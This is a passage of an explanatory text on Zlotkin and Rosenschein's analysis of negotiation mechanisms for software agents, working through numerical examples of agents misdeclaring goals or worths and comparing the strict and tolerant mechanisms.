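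An agent can also gain by lying when the agents have no common subgoal. In a version of the multi-plan example, each agent wants to reverse a different stack, each goal is worth 8, and honest agents again gain 2 each. Agent 1 claims that it would be equally satisfied with another arrangement, which it could reach alone at a cost of 6. Helping agent 1 with its real goal still costs less than carrying out the invented alternative, so the agents plan for the real one. But they now treat its goal as worth only 6, which raises the product-maximising probability that it wins to 13/24. Its real utility is 13/24 × 8 − 2, or about 2.33. Zlotkin and Rosenschein call this an "interference decoy".

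The SOD paper reports finding no mechanism that gives agents a reason to tell the truth when goals are unknown. It has no counterpart to the TOD results that rule out particular lies for a whole class of domains. A liar still needs to know a good deal about the other agent's goal, since a false goal that leads to the wrong final state may be worth nothing.

### Known goals but private worth

Sometimes an agent's goal is obvious but its worth is not. When two agents approach a narrow bridge from opposite ends, each can see that the other wants to cross, but not how long it is willing to wait. The stand-alone costs are then common knowledge, and the agents declare only their worths.

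Each agent wants to declare a low worth, but not so low that no deal remains. In the earlier encounter with two gray blocks and stand-alone costs of 2, the joint plan has roles costing 2 and 6. With true worths of 3 and 6, honest declarations give expected costs of 2.5 and 5.5. If agent 2 declares 5 instead of 6, the costs become 3 and 5, so agent 2 saves half a unit. If it declares 4, the declared worths total 7, less than the plan's total cost of 8, and the agents get nothing. Zlotkin and Rosenschein call this a free-rider problem.

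They propose two mechanisms, which differ in only one of three situations.

- If both agents declare at least their stand-alone costs, they negotiate as if the declarations were true.
- If only one does, it can make the other a take-it-or-leave-it offer, or simply achieve its own goal alone.
- If neither does, the strict mechanism ends the talks and nobody acts. The tolerant mechanism lets the agents negotiate anyway.

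The paper's wording requires a declared worth "greater than" the stand-alone cost, but agents following its recommended strategy often declare exactly that cost, so an equal declaration must also satisfy the requirement. In encounters that are cooperative for at least one agent, the strategy is to declare the higher of the stand-alone cost and the cost of the cheaper role, or the agent's true worth if that is lower. For example, if both agents can achieve their goals alone at a cost of 4 each or together at 2 each, each declares 4 even if its goal is worth 6.

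The mechanisms trade stability against efficiency only when both agents would benefit from cooperating but neither would pursue its goal alone. Suppose each goal is worth 4 and would cost an agent 5 to achieve alone, while a joint plan has one role that costs 1 and another that costs 5. If a fair coin assigned the roles, each agent would have an expected cost of 3 and an expected utility of 1. Both agents follow the strategy and declare 4.

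Under the strict mechanism, both declarations are below 5, so the talks end and the agents lose a deal that would have helped them both. Under the tolerant mechanism they make the deal, but either could do better by declaring 2. The declared worths would then add up to exactly 6, the total cost of the plan. The liar's expected cost and utility would both be 2, and the other agent would gain nothing. If both declared 2, they would have no deal. Zlotkin and Rosenschein add that an agent may not dare to try this, because it would have to know the other's worth and strategy to be sure of gaining.

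The strict mechanism is stable here only under the assumption that no agent declares more than its true worth. An agent that declared 6 would win the right to make an offer. It could propose a lottery with expected costs of 2.5 for itself and 3.5 for the other agent, which would accept because a gain of 0.5 is better than nothing. The first agent would gain 1.5 by exaggerating. This is risky because if the other agent refused, the rules would require the first agent to achieve its goal alone at a cost of 5, for a loss of 1.

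When the encounter is a compromise for both agents, the recommended strategy changes. Each agent declares its stand-alone cost plus half the coordination overhead, or its true worth if that is lower. In the gray-blocks encounter, that sum is 4. With true worths of 4 and 5, both agents declare 4, which is just enough to cover the plan, and both mechanisms are stable and efficient. With true worths of 3 and 6, they declare 3 and 4 and reach no deal, although their true worths would cover the plan. Agent 2 would have done better to declare 5. Neither mechanism is stable or efficient here.

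Both mechanisms are also stable but inefficient when one agent would have to compromise and its worth is below the cost of the lower-cost role. Zlotkin and Rosenschein conjecture that allowing semi-cooperative or multi-plan deals would make the results stable and efficient in these last two cases, but they don't work this out. In the other six of their nine cases, both mechanisms are stable and efficient.

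The SOD paper is inconsistent about whether these mechanisms lead agents to tell the truth. It says early on that the authors can construct an incentive compatible mechanism for unknown worths, but after the analysis it says that the mechanism is not incentive compatible. The second statement is correct, because an agent whose goal is worth 6 may do best to declare 4.
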